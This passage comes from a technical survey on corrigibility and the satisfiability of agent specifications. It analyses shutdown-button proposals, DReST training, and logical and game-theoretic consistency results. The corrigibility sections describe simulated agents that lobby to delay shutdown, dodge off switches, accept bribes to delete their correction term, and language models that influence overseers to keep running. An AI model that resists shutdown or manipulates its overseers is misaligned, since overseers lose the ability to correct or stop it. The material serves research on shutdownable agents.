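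The agent switches to electric cars after the press, but it lobbies to delay the press. If each act of lobbying delays the press by two steps, the press never comes during the factory's 25-step life. A higher reward for electric cars after the press can stop the lobbying, but in the simulations that reward has to be 2. The agent delays the press at 1.5 and hurries it at 2.5. The fixed reward for shutdown in the 2015 model had the same problem.

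Holtman's recipe gives the agent a correction at the moment of the press:

f = V_N − V_S.

V_N is the total discounted reward the agent would have gone on to earn under its original goals, and V_S is the total it can earn under its new ones. With this correction, the simulated agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, no matter how effective lobbying would be.

Armstrong's correction term was similar, but this one depends on the state of the world when the button is pressed. That removes the agent's incentive to build the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. After tails, the correction compensates the agent only for what it would have earned in that case, which is nothing.

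The correction alone leaves the agent indifferent between helpers that can be stopped and helpers that can't. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent with the new goals could not earn at least 5. The agent then chooses a second assembly line that obeys a stop signal. It also gives up one car to protect its electric line from a later breakdown. Holtman adds a sixth condition to the five from 2015, which is that the agent maintains equipment it will need after the button press.

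The claim that the agent meets all six conditions rests on several kinds of evidence:

| Condition | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the new goals after a press | Proof | The agent can keep its reward function intact, and neither rewards nor physics depend on which reward function it holds |
| Follow the original goals before a press | Proof | The same |
| Don't prevent or cause a press | Argument and simulation | Interfering with the button uses up resources |
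| Build only helpers that can be stopped | Simulation, plus an argument about helpers with partial tasks | Capable agents want helpers that they can redirect |
| Maintain the equipment needed after a press | Simulation | The surroundings don't prevent it |

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the assumption about resources. It interferes with the button if doing so raises car production by 1%, but not if doing so lowers production by 1%. Helpers with partial tasks are another weak point. The rewards count only finished cars, so a helper that keeps making petrol engines after the button is pressed doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to make that helper stoppable.

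The proofs also do not cover hostile surroundings. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars and accepts six. When there is a penalty of 10,000 for changing its own reward function, it refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006.

Accepting correction can lead the agent to waste effort even in friendly surroundings, because before the button is pressed it plans as if its original goals will stay in force. In one run, it spends its last step before the press improving a petrol line that it will never use.

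Holtman also mentions a later example in which an agent provably meets all six conditions but may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". An agent that meets every condition proves that the listed conditions are compatible, but not that the list includes everything the designer wanted.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use conditions on behaviour, which people can test without knowing how an agent works inside. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three:

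- **Obedience.** If the person asks for shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents are certain to shut down.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, shutdown has a higher expected utility for them than letting the agent continue.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, which represents a neutral outcome.

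Caution prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. If shutdown would be a disaster, even a vigilant person would not ask for it.

The example is a chatbot that can manipulate its user and ignore requests to stop. Suppose the user is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from further conversation, and shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that neither manipulates nor disobeys meets all three conditions. The user stops it when the conversation is harmful and lets it continue otherwise, so its expected utility for the user is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

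Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable agent gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, the person asks for shutdown and the agent obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, and the caution condition guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

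An agent that always shuts down also passes, as long as shutdown is worth at least 0. It obeys every request, and letting it "continue" has the same result as stopping it, so the person never has a reason to ask and counts as vigilant without doing anything. Carey and Everitt need an explicit clause against indiscriminate shutdown in one of their theorems. They also describe an algorithm that maximises a task reward subject to the three conditions, which favours agents that do useful work.

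That algorithm is guaranteed to produce a shutdown instructable agent only if some policy meets the conditions, so each new setting still needs an example of such a policy. Checking vigilance and caution also requires knowing what the person really values. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who knew this could simply build an agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as explaining plans to people and preferring reversible actions, but their guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1.

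The conditions also permit some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person might still prefer to let it continue.

Comparing existing methods against one definition is still useful. Carey and Everitt examine "causal indifference", in which the agent's score is the sum of its expected task reward in a world where it is told to continue and its expected shutdown reward in a world where it is told to stop. The agent can't gain by changing which instruction it receives, but it has to prepare for both. In the earlier example of construction software, the agent would score 10 + 0 with obedient machines and 10.01 − 1,000,000 with disobedient ones, so it would write the obedient software that Armstrong's correction failed to secure. It would still have no particular reason to keep people well informed, so vigilance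 could fail.

### A witness that relied on having no errors

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent is uncertain about what a person values and treats the person's instructions as evidence. An order to shut down is evidence that stopping is best, so the agent obeys without code written specifically for shutdown. Earlier theorems had established this obedience for agents with correct beliefs about the person's possible values.

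*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) keeps this kind of agent but allows for a programming error. A parameter θ, known only to the person, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a sign error in the agent's code makes it believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, since both possible values, 2 and 54, are greater than 1.

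When θ is 1, this mistake costs the person 50. It happens 5% of the time and so lowers the expected result by 2.5. No run can earn more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever instructions they give. Carey then tries several forms of shutdown:

| Arrangement | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Negative |
| The code forces it to obey | 0.9 |
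| The code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the place where the order works | Negative |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| As above, with compensation for lost reward, and avoidance slightly costly | Positive |
| As above, with compensation for lost reward, and avoidance slightly profitable | Negative |

A large reward produces a degenerate witness, because the agent shuts down even when its code is correct. Compensation works only if the agent loses something by avoiding the order, as in the car factory. Carey doubts that designers can count on this, because an agent might find another use for the materials or computing power in its shutdown mechanism.

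The earlier theorems are still correct, but their assumptions rule out the situation in which people most need a shutdown button. When designers list a witness's assumptions, they should ask of each one whether the specification is meant to hold even if that assumption fails.

### Five weighted scores

Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* rewards deference directly, so the agent defers even if it is wrong about what people want. In a game with one round, the assistant can act at once, which disables its off switch, or shut itself down. It can also propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the assistant off. The assistant can send messages too. It maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅ of five scores:

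1. U₁ is 1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it acts at once or shuts itself down.
2. U₂ is 0 minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. U₃ is 1 if all the assistant's messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. U₄ falls from 0 towards −1 as the assistant's choice changes the prospects for a range of other goals.
5. U₅ is the value of the task, between −B and B.

The weights are positive, decrease from α₁ to α₅, and satisfy three inequalities:

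α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

Here c is a negative number no lower than −1. The last inequality ensures that a loss of |c| on the fourth score outweighs any possible gain on the task. Nayebi's theorem is that every optimal assistant waits whenever it can, preserves its off switch, tells the truth and has no impact on the other goals. Subject to these requirements, it maximises the task score.

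For example, if B = 1 and c = −0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the inequalities. On the first component, waiting scores 20 more than acting at once. The third, fourth and fifth components can offset at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 of that, so waiting has the higher total score.

The second weight appears in none of the three inequalities, and the second score, U₂, is 0 whatever the assistant does. Nayebi counts the switch as working if an off command leads to a shutdown state, but defines shutdown states to include every state that an off command leads to, so the switch counts as working everywhere. The first step of the witness method is meant to catch this kind of mistake. The assistant still keeps its switch because U₁ penalises acting at once, but U₂ has no effect unless shutdown states are defined independently of the off command.

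Whether the assistant meets the fifth 2015 condition depends on how you read "otherwise". Suppose the task is worth 1 and the person wrongly refuses it 20% of the time. An agent that maximised Uₙ until someone switched it off would act at once and get 1. Nayebi's assistant waits for the person's decision and so expects 0.8. It therefore meets the condition only on the weaker reading, in which the other conditions take priority over maximising Uₙ.

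Even on that reading, the game barely tests the condition. It has only one task action, so an assistant that must wait can choose only which true messages to send. A better test would let it choose among several proposals. The assistant is still more useful than one that always shuts down, since it does whatever people approve, but the results depend on how well people judge. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions in this game and still leave people worse off on average. Adding Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution rules this out.

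The theorem doesn't contradict Nayebi's impossibility result, even though a weighted sum is still a single reward, because the two results use different payoffs. In the one-round game, waiting earns a large reward and the agent can't tamper with its rewards. If we added an action that replaced the whole weighted sum with a larger constant, an agent that valued the replacement would take that action.

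The weights don't create a strict order of priority. With the weights above, a loss of 0.1 on the fourth score lowers the total by 0.5, and a gain of 1 on the task more than offsets that. The guarantee therefore requires |c| to be no larger than the smallest loss that can occur.

Nayebi also considers an assistant that has learned the scores imperfectly. If its estimate of the total is off by at most ε₁ and its policy falls short of the best one by at most ε₂, the probability that it fails to wait, lies or has an unwanted impact is at most C(ε₂ + 4ε₁). For these weights C is 3.2, so if ε₂ + 4ε₁ is 0.01, the bound is 3.2%. Another theorem extends this kind of bound to longer interactions and to agents that create copies of themselves.

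### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Holtman's and Nayebi's agents each maximise a single number, so their preferences are complete. Thornley's proposal gives up completeness, and the earlier agent with four possible runs is a small example that meets the proposal's conditions. That agent prefers better work among runs of the same length and has no preference between runs of different lengths. The example leaves open whether such preferences would stop an agent from resisting shutdown and whether training can produce them.

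Thornley and colleagues define preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent in the wider world can rarely choose the length of a run outright. It chooses between actions that make various lengths more or less likely. They argue that an agent with no preference between lengths would be neutral, meaning that it would never give up anything to make one length more likely than another, just as someone who is happy to toss a coin between two options has no reason to pay to bias the coin. If so, choosing at random between lengths would not lead the agent to resist shutdown half the time.

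The argument uses three further assumptions:

- If the agent lacks a preference between two prospects, it prefers not to pay to shift probability between them.
- The agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among those that remain.
- For every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that involves the same possible lengths, is at least as good at every length, and is better at one or more.

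The last assumption again requires resistance to cost something. Thornley and colleagues defend all three but call the argument "somewhat speculative".

Neutrality also doesn't guarantee that an agent meets the 2015 condition about successors. A neutral agent would build helpers that ignore shutdown commands if they improved its results at every length. Supporters of the proposal reply that exact copies would be neutral too, and that an agent wouldn't use resources to hide its helpers from people just to avoid an earlier shutdown.

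### Training with DReST

An ordinary reward teaches an agent to choose whichever length earns the most. Thornley and colleagues use a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and can't tell which round it is in. In round i, a coin of value v earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

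Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one twice. In the third round, the exponent is 2 − 1 = 1 for another long run, which multiplies the reward by 0.9, and 0 − 1 = −1 for a short run, which multiplies it by about 1.11. Alternating would be a good strategy, but the agent can't keep track of the rounds, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy does this whenever the series has more than one round.

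Usefulness measures the average share of coins that the agent collects, out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is, from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even chance between two lengths.

In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always press it and collect a coin worth 3. DReST agents press it about half the time, and when they don't, they collect a coin worth 2.

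In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids that were not used in training.

| Experiment | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornley and colleagues, one grid | Ordinary | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| | DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| Cullen and colleagues, PPO on new grids | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
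| | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Cullen and colleagues, A2C on new grids | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues report that DReST raised usefulness by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C, although the averages in their table give 17% for A2C. On the training grids, agents with an ordinary reward were more useful. The gain therefore comes from better performance on new grids, and they suggest that random choices kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

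They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to keep it running. It did so 91% of the time when trained with an ordinary reward and 47% of the time when trained with DReST.

The team later ran a larger test with two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of its 500 prompts offered a way to make a longer run more likely by giving up some of the score. Suppose a short run scores 10, a long run scores 20, and the two are equally likely, so the average is 15. Giving up 1 point to raise the chance of a long run to 90% brings the average to 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18. A model that maximises its expected score therefore accepts the trade, while a neutral model declines it because the score is lower at each length.

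After DReST training, Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to under 1% for Qwen, and from 53% to 0 for Llama. This is substantial progress, since the training prompts included no such gambles. But a neutral agent never gives anything up to influence shutdown, and Qwen would still do so in almost a third of cases if it chose according to its probabilities. Llama also learned something slightly different from neutrality, because it tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length.

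A trained agent shows that a particular method can produce the behaviour, which a proof about optimal policies can't do. Training may never reach the optimum, and it can have effects that the theory leaves out, such as better performance on new grids or Llama's extra reluctance. But an experiment covers only the cases tested, while the proof about DReST covers every optimal policy in its setting. Good behaviour on 500 prompts is weak evidence about what a system would do if it recognised an unusually good opportunity to resist shutdown.

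### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly when a longer run would let them achieve more. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid, while a neutral agent chooses at random between the best two-step run and the best five-step run. Both agents receive the maximum score for usefulness, because each collects as many coins as it can in the time it has chosen.

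If the two-step run yields one coin and the longer run yields two, the neutral agent collects 1.5 on average and the ordinary agent 2. If the longer run yields 100 coins instead, the averages are 50.5 and 100. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit. As a share of what the ordinary agent collects, the loss stays below half when there are two lengths, but it can be larger when there are more, because the neutral agent chooses the best length less often.

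Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you would be better off keeping the money whether or not you go to jail, so you shouldn't pay. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best at each length and ignores its influence on which length it gets.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, as Thorstad notes. They chose it because an agent that reliably extended its run to collect more coins would have a preference between lengths, and such agents might resist shutdown. The loss therefore follows directly from the lack of preference they want.

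How much neutrality limits what an agent achieves depends on who controls the length of a run. If people decide when to stop the agent, it can still work as well as possible in the time they allow. Neutrality is more limiting when the agent has to keep itself running to finish a job, for example by renewing its own server contract. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure what neutral agents achieve in total, however long they run.

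## Building a mathematical model of axioms about belief and preference

To show that axioms about preference or belief can all be true together, one usually builds a mathematical structure in which every axiom is true, which logicians call a model of the axioms. A small example agent can show that conditions on what an agent does are satisfiable, but these axioms concern how an agent's attitudes relate to each other, so the usual example is a mathematical structure.

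If the axioms have a model, they are consistent. Valid rules of proof lead from true statements only to true statements, so anything that follows from the axioms is true in the model. A contradiction isn't true in any structure, so it can't follow from them. Models can also show that an axiom isn't redundant. If some structure makes one axiom false and all the others true, that axiom doesn't follow from the others, and logicians call it independent of them.

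### Four ways to rank lotteries

Standard theories of rational choice apply completeness and transitivity to lotteries, which give each possible prize some probability. They add an axiom called independence, under which mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change how the agent ranks the two. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z runs X with probability p and Z otherwise. Under independence, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for all X, Y and Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

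Suppose the prizes are gold, silver and nothing. Let g be a lottery's chance of gold and w its chance of winning either metal. Here are four agents that rank these lotteries:

| Agent | X ≽ Y when | Complete | Transitive | Independence axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | g + w is at least as high for X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both | g and w are each at least as high for X | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tie | Y is not better than X on one score and at least as good on the other | Yes | No | Yes |
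| Worst | X's worst possible prize is at least as good as Y's | Yes | Yes | No |

Total maximises expected utility, with gold worth 2, silver 1 and nothing 0. It meets all three axioms, so they are consistent. The independence axiom holds for Total, Both and Tie because mixing X and Y with the same Z multiplies each difference between their scores by p, which can't reverse it.

Both has a gap between certain silver, which is better on w, and a coin toss between gold and nothing, which is better on g. Tie is indifferent between these two, and also between the coin toss and a 90% chance of silver. But it prefers certain silver to a 90% chance of silver, so its preferences aren't transitive. Worst prefers certain gold to certain silver, but when each is mixed half and half with nothing, it is indifferent between the two mixtures.

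So no two of the axioms imply the third. A designer who gives up completeness, as in the example with four runs, can still keep transitivity and the independence axiom. Software can search for examples like these when the structures are small.

An agent that is indifferent between all lotteries also meets the three axioms. Its existence proves that the axioms are consistent, but not that an agent with goals can meet them. Requiring the agent to prefer gold to nothing excludes this example and still admits Total.

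Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires the Archimedean property. An agent that first minimises the chance of getting nothing, and uses the chance of gold only to break ties, satisfies the other three axioms but violates this one. It prefers guaranteed silver to any mixture of gold and nothing, however small the chance of nothing. The robot that puts shutdown instructions ahead of every other task has the same kind of preferences.

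### Types and the regress of beliefs

Game theorists used an important idea about belief for years before they had a model that showed how general it was. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each firm's best price depends on what it believes about the other's costs, on what it thinks the other believes about its own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

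Harsanyi's remedy was to imagine that chance assigns each player a type before the game starts. The type determines what the player wants and knows. Each player sees only their own type, but everyone knows the probabilities with which chance assigns the types. A player's beliefs about the other player's type then replace the regress.

Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives an example with two types for each player. In terms of the two firms, it looks like this:

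| Type | Beliefs about the other firm |
|---|---|
| Ann 1 | Certainly a high price and type Bob 1 |
| Ann 2 | 0.3: high price, type Bob 2; 0.7: low price, type Bob 2 |
| Bob 1 | 0.5: high price, type Ann 2; 0.5: low price, type Ann 1 |
| Bob 2 | Certainly a low price and type Ann 2 |

Ann 1 is certain that Bob charges a high price. She is also certain that he considers her two prices equally likely, and that he gives probability 0.5 to her being 70% confident that his price is low. We can derive beliefs at any level in the same way, so four rows specify infinitely many beliefs.

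This small example proves that players with types are possible, so Harsanyi's results were never vacuous. The open question was whether types can represent every coherent set of beliefs about beliefs. If they couldn't, a theorem about players with types might not apply to players whose beliefs no type could represent.

Answering this question required a universal type space, which contains all such sets of beliefs. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, constructed one and proved that games with finitely many states can approximate any game of this kind. Siniscalchi also credits two 1979 constructions, one by Armbruster and Böge and the other by Böge and Eisele.

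A later version by Brandenburger and Dekel, which Siniscalchi explains, works as follows:

1. Ann's first-order belief is a probability distribution over Bob's prices.
2. Her second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each consisting of a price and a first-order belief that Bob might hold. The pairs show whether she thinks his price makes sense given what he believes.
3. The same step produces a belief at every higher level.
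4. Remove any hierarchy whose levels disagree. For example, Ann's first-order belief can't give a high price probability 0.6 if her second-order belief implies 0.8.
5. Remove any hierarchy in which Ann isn't certain that Bob's levels agree, that he is certain hers do, and so on.

Each remaining hierarchy corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over Bob's prices and Bob's remaining hierarchies, and every such distribution corresponds to a hierarchy. The hierarchies can therefore serve as types themselves.

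Mertens and Zamir relied on topological assumptions, which concern how close beliefs or states are to one another. Heifetz and Samet (1998) did without them in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*. They also note that describing types explicitly, level by level, had long hindered the analysis of games with incomplete information. If Harsanyi had waited for the universal space, the theory would have gone without a workable method for over a decade.

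### A demand that no model can meet

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler (2006) asked for a different kind of richness, with beliefs described by possibilities instead of probabilities. In each of her states, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible and rules out the rest, and Bob does the same with hers. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it is true in every state of his that she considers possible. She assumes it if it is true in all of those states and no others. Suppose Bob may be calm, angry or asleep, and Ann considers only "calm" possible. She believes both that he is calm and that he is awake, but she assumes only that he is calm. A player's assumption is their strongest belief, which implies all the others.

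Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, call a model assumption-complete if, for every statement about one player that is true in some state, the other player has a state that assumes it. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that no model is assumption-complete for all statements of first-order logic, which here means statements about who considers what possible, built with words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some". The proof relies on this sentence:

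*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Let D be the statement that, in every state Ann considers possible for Bob, he rules out the state she is in. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

- If D is true of Ann, take any state of Bob's that she considers possible. By D, Bob rules her state out in it. But he assumes D there, so he considers every state in which D is true possible, including hers.
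- If D is false of Ann, she considers possible some state in which Bob considers her state possible. But he assumes D there, so he considers only states in which D is true possible, and D must be true of her.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann cannot have a state with this belief. But an assumption-complete model would have to include such a state. Brandenburger and Keisler show that D would be true somewhere in such a model, so Bob would have a state that assumes D. Ann would then have a state that assumes, and therefore believes, that Bob assumes D.

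Brandenburger had earlier obtained a weaker result by counting. A set always has more subsets than members, so Ann and Bob can't each have a state for every set of the other's states. But players may need to assume only what they can express in some language, and a language can have far fewer statements than there are sets. The later theorem rules out assumption-completeness even under that restriction.

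Small changes to the demand make it satisfiable again. If players only have to believe each statement, we can give each of them infinitely many states and pair each of Ann's states with a different one of Bob's, leaving none of his unpaired. In each of her states, Ann considers only the paired state possible, so she believes every statement that is true in it. Any statement that is true in some state of Bob's is therefore one that Ann believes in some state of hers. Doing the same for Bob completes the model. If only Ann has to be able to assume everything, we can give her one state for each nonempty set of Bob's states. Brandenburger and Keisler also construct models in which both players can assume everything they can express in a language without "not". The players in those models can express the negation of D but not D.

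Brandenburger and Keisler also narrow down which beliefs a model must lack. They list six simple statements, from a tautology to "Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", and prove that every model lacks a required belief about at least one of them. They then build a model that has every required belief about the first five, so the sixth can't be left off the list.

The sentence resembles Moore's paradox, "it is raining but I don't believe it", which can be true although its speaker can't sensibly believe it. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada, 2026) compares the two. An agent with consistent beliefs could still believe a Moore sentence if it didn't know what it believed. In the Brandenburger–Keisler case, consistent beliefs are enough for a contradiction, so the contradiction remains even if the agent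 doesn't know its own beliefs. Yamada also gives a short proof for longer chains, in which one player has a belief about a second player's belief about a third's, and so on until the last player's assumption concerns the first.

These results matter to game theory because some explanations of how rational players behave require a model with every relevant belief. Brandenburger and Keisler point out that such explanations have to restrict the players' language. A rich model can also exclude the players the theorist cares about. In *Supplement to "Admissibility in Games"* (2008), Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler discuss a proof that, under certain conditions, a complete structure contains no players who are rational, assume the others are rational, assume the others assume this too, and so on. Anything one proves about such players in that structure is then vacuously true.

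### A reasoner that true theorems can mislead

Probabilities for mathematical statements raise a similar problem. A reasoner that hasn't yet found a proof of a statement x may give it a probability and revise that as it sees proofs of other statements. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, the AI researcher Abram Demski showed that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can manipulate a broad class of such reasoners without ever presenting a false one. The simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, has these conditions:

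- A program can compute the reasoner's probabilities.
- The probabilities respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- No theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, has probability 0.
- On seeing a proof of t, the reasoner updates by Bayes' rule on the fact that t is true.
- Theorems may arrive in any order.

If x has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some sequence of theorems brings that probability as close to 0 as the manipulator likes, and another brings it as close to 1.

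The proof starts with a theorem t that the reasoner considers no more than 50% likely given x. Such a theorem must exist because otherwise, given x, every theorem would be more than 50% likely and every disprovable statement less than 50% likely. A program could then use these probabilities to separate theorems from disprovable statements, but logicians have proved that no program that always gives an answer can do so.

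The manipulator now proves "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. Suppose x has probability 0.5, and t has probability 0.4 given x. The update keeps the 0.2 probability that x and t are both true and the 0.5 probability that x is false, so the probability of x falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Each such step at least halves the odds of x, so ten of them reduce even odds to less than 1 in 1,000. Doing the same with "not x" raises the probability of x again. Demski gives a real example of a consequence that can lower belief in an assumption. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size.

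Demski's main theorem covers a reasoner that updates on the fact that t is provable instead of on t, and whose probabilities obey GLS, a logic of provability in which everything provable is true. The manipulator can lower the probability of x if the reasoner is uncertain whether x is disprovable, and raise it if the reasoner is uncertain whether x is provable. For some statements the manipulator can always do both, so their probabilities can swing back and forth without settling. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski later called the choice of GLS highly questionable. But Garrabrant's version doesn't use GLS, so rejecting it doesn't solve the problem. Demski also argues in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* that the manipulator doesn't have to find steps that halve the odds, because weaker ones can be enough.

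### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a reasoner, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists this manipulation. Its prior is defined by a process that draws sentences one after another from a distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability. The process discards any sentence that contradicts the ones already kept by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. The prior probability of a sentence is the probability that the process ever keeps it.

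Demski had already proposed a similar prior in which, according to Jeremy Hahn, shorter sentences are more likely to be drawn. Eisenstat's innovation was to treat the sequence as the order in which the reasoner learns things. When the nth proof to arrive proves t, the reasoner updates on "the nth sentence is t".

| Condition | Demski and Garrabrant's result | Eisenstat's reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Yes | Yes, to any desired accuracy |
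| Respects "and", "or" and "not" | Yes | Yes |
| Gives no theorem probability 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Theorems may arrive in any order | Yes | Yes |
| Updates by Bayes' rule on | "t is true" | "the nth sentence is t" |

Only the last condition changed. The impossibility result is still correct, and it would apply to Eisenstat's prior if the reasoner updated on the truth of t. Approximating the probabilities doesn't avoid the result either, because by the same argument the odds still fall by a fixed factor, though one slightly closer to 1.

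While x is undecided, it could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(x). "Not x" could also be next, so the probability of x is at most 1 − μ(not x). If μ gives x 0.02 and "not x" 0.01, the probability of x stays between 2% and 99% until x is proved or disproved, whatever else is proved in the meantime. A proof of "x implies t" doesn't make x less likely to be drawn next. It means that if x is drawn, t must be true as well.

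The probabilities also converge, even for statements that nobody ever proves or disproves. Before x or "not x" is drawn, the sequence is very unlikely to include anything outside some large but finite set of sentences. Only finitely many logical relations hold among those sentences, and once the reasoner knows them, further theorems hardly change the probability of x. The limit depends on which theorems are eventually proved, not on their order.

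These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, points out that μ can give more than a tiny probability to only finitely many sentences. For all the rest, the permitted range is almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, and a manipulator can still move the probability within that range for a while. The reasoner also never suspects manipulation, because it expects the next sentence to be an ordinary draw from μ however one-sided the proofs have been. Eisenstat's reasoner shows that the five conditions are compatible with convergence, but good judgement about unproved statements would require more. Logical induction, another approach, also resists manipulation but isn't strictly Bayesian.

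### Models that differ from the agents they describe

A model can satisfy every axiom and still be unlike the agents the theorist has in mind. In the universal type space, for example, players have infinitely many levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs. Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that the standard framework treats players as if they reasoned to infinite depth, and extends the definition of a type to cover players who reason to only a finite depth. A proof that uses every level may not apply to a player who stops after three levels.

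A model also doesn't have to be computable. Suppose a reasoner's probabilities must obey the usual laws and give every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1. Giving probability 1 to every true sentence about the whole numbers and 0 to every false one meets this requirement. But no program can compute these probabilities, or any others that meet the requirement, because it could then separate theorems from disprovable statements, which no program can do. Eisenstat's reasoner remains computable because at each stage it enforces only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". If every theorem of Peano arithmetic eventually arrives, the reasoner's probabilities approach an uncomputable distribution that meets the full requirement.

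## Fixed-point theorems for agents that predict themselves and each other

Unlike the truth of a mathematical statement, an agent's behaviour can depend on what is predicted about it, because the agent may know the prediction and act on it. A specification that demands accurate predictions of such an agent can therefore be unsatisfiable, even if the predictor has unlimited intelligence and computing power.

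### An agent that does the opposite

Suppose a predictor announces whether an agent will pull a lever, and the agent then does the opposite. No predictor can be correct about this agent. If we write 1 for pulling the lever and 0 for leaving it alone, the agent responds to a prediction x by doing 1 − x. A correct prediction would have to satisfy x = 1 − x, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

The equation does have a solution, ½. If the predictor announces a probability x and the agent pulls the lever with probability 1 − x, then a forecast of ½ is accurate, because ½ is a fixed point of the function f(x) = 1 − x, which maps each announced probability to the actual one.

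Forecasting a probability doesn't help if the agent reacts too sharply to the forecast. Suppose it always pulls the lever when the forecast probability of pulling is ½ or less, and never pulls it when the forecast is higher. Then every forecast is wrong, because the true probability is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The same problem arises between agents that nobody designed to be contrary. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code and can predict each other correctly. Whatever they choose, one player loses and could have won by switching, so it would have switched if it had predicted its opponent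 correctly.

Running the opponent's code doesn't solve this, because if both players try, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program stops, doesn't help either, because the opponent can consult the oracle too and is then no longer an ordinary program.

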